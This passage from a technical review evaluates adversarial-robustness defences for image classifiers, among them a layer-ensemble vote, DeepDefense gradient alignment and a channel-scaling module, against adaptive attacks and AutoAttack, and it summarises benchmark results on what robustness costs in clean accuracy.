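| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| computed on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| more averaging, tuned steps, loss based on logits | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| best of this attack and a similar one based on Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

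This adaptive attack removed each obstacle in turn, using only known techniques. The figures come from 100 test images, with ten repetitions to average out the noise, so they could be off by several points, but not by 50.

The first version of the attack also had a bug, which Stanislav Fort found. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the output of the one before, so the total perturbation could reach ten times the permitted size. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program runs the defence on them, which makes such errors easier to catch. The figures above are from the corrected attack.

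### Were the probes wrong?

The original measurement concerned attacks on the final output, so the failure of the defence doesn't refute it. The adaptive attack averages the logits from every layer in the vote, which makes each of those layers part of its objective. It can therefore succeed against all of them even if an attack on the output alone leaves most of them correct.

It does refute the argument for a defence based on that measurement. One perturbation of 8/255 can evidently mislead enough layers to win the vote, so finding the correct class in the middle layers did not show that those layers were hard to fool.

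There is still little evidence about individual layers. The adaptive attack results cover only the combined answer, which can be wrong while some layers remain right. The defended network also differs from the plain ResNet-152 in the probe experiment because it was trained, together with its intermediate classifiers, on stacked, noisy copies of images. Running the probes on the final adversarial examples would show how many layers the attack changed.

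The human-looking perturbations were also a poor guide to robustness. An earlier defence, ME-Net, had the same property and also proved to have little robustness. Jie Zhang and colleagues placed the front end in a similar tradition, listing biologically inspired visual processing among the older ideas that had failed as defences.

### Aligning gradients with features

DeepDefense, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to block the disturbance at several layers during training. For the features F_i at layer i, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to those features and rewards a high cosine between the two:

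total loss = task loss + Σ_i β_i · (1 − cos(F_i, ∇_(F_i) loss))

where β_i sets the strength at each layer. If the gradient points exactly along the features, a small disturbance perpendicular to them leaves the loss unchanged. Lin and colleagues argue that most harmful disturbances are perpendicular, because one parallel to the features only makes the existing signal stronger or weaker.

The argument has a gap because the cosine controls the direction of the gradient but not its length, and an attacker can move along the features. With the same margin, a gradient 100 times as long lets a perturbation one hundredth the size change the label, whichever way the gradient points. The alignment also carried over poorly to new images. In the three layers where Lin and colleagues applied it, the cosine was about 0.94 on training images but only 0.52 to 0.54 on test images. At 0.54, the part of the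 gradient perpendicular to the features is still 84% as long as the whole gradient.

The results on CIFAR-10 look impressive at first. The figures are averages over five training runs, for images that all the compared networks classified correctly before the attack:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 74.6% |
| Square Attack | 8.1% | 27.9% | 57.3% |
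| Auto-PGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 0.0% | 28.0% | 19.4% |

The last row reverses the ranking, and since a network is only as robust as its worst result, DeepDefense is less robust than adversarial training. In the second row, Square Attack did more damage to DeepDefense than PGD did, even though it uses no gradients. An attack with more information should do at least as well as one with less, so the gradients PGD used were probably misleading.

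Lin and colleagues also list results for AutoAttack, but these can't be right. They give the ordinary network 86.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, which alone reduces the network's accuracy to 0.1%. Without valid AutoAttack results or an adaptive attack, the evaluation is too weak to show that aligning gradients stops the disturbance.

### Turning channels up and down

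Yan and colleagues showed that attacks activate channels that count against the correct class. Their defence, CIFS, suppresses these channels. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) retested CIFS on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 images with disturbances of up to 8/255. CIFS raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 51.3%, but lowered it under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 43.7%.

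Gonçalves and colleagues scale the channels instead of suppressing them. Their module sits after the last residual stage of the ResNet-18 and sorts the channels into two groups with a small learned layer. If s₁ is the summed size of all the activations and s₂ that of the first group, the module computes

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

In normal use, the module multiplies the first group by 1 − f and the second by f. With s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 100, f is 0.67, so the first group keeps a third of its strength and the second keeps two thirds. During training, the module also produces an amplified version, with factors of 1 + f and 2 − f. Extra loss terms penalise the network if the weakened version of an attacked image has a higher loss than the amplified version, and train it to make the logits from the weakened versions of clean and attacked images more similar.

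Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the trained network with the module switched off:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial training alone | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| trained with the module, tested with it off | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| trained and tested with the module | 58.66% | 47.28% |

The total gain is 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. With the module off, 2.4 points of the AutoAttack gain remain, so they come from the way the extra losses trained the rest of the network. Switching the module on adds 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, as we would expect if weakening the channels mainly makes the network harder for PGD to attack.

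The results also give little reason to prefer any particular layer for the module. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.0% with the module after the first residual stage and 47.3% with it after the fourth. Using two modules, one after the third stage and one after the fourth, lowered accuracy to 36.9%.

This evaluation is much stronger than DeepDefense's. It covers three image collections, two architectures and three kinds of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet gained 3.4 points under AutoAttack. But the main results rely on standard attacks, and AutoAttack had left the layer ensemble with 62% accuracy. A fair adaptive test would compute perturbations with the module off, or with its scaling factors held fixed, and then apply them with the module on.

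### The best results so far

Nearly all the networks at the top of the rankings rely on adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 networks listed by RobustBench and published up to 2024. The most robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16 using Amini and colleagues' MeanSparse method. It classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 classified 44.04% correctly in the same test. AutoAttack still changes about one in five of the newer network's correct labels.

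No proof certifies the 75.28%, and the collapse of the layer ensemble is a reason for caution. But adversarial training has a much better record. Jie Zhang and colleagues describe it as the only kind of uncertified defence that has not eventually been broken.

Bunzel's main question was what robustness costs on ordinary images. For each robust network, he looked for the accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training. The last column below uses only exact matches, which exist for 90 of the 186:

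| Images and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Networks can lose more accuracy on clean pictures when the budget is larger. Adversarial training at 16 levels lowered the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 on clean ImageNet pictures from 78.9% to 62.3%, and their denoising blocks recovered three of those points. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap to the best ordinary network, at 4.3 points.
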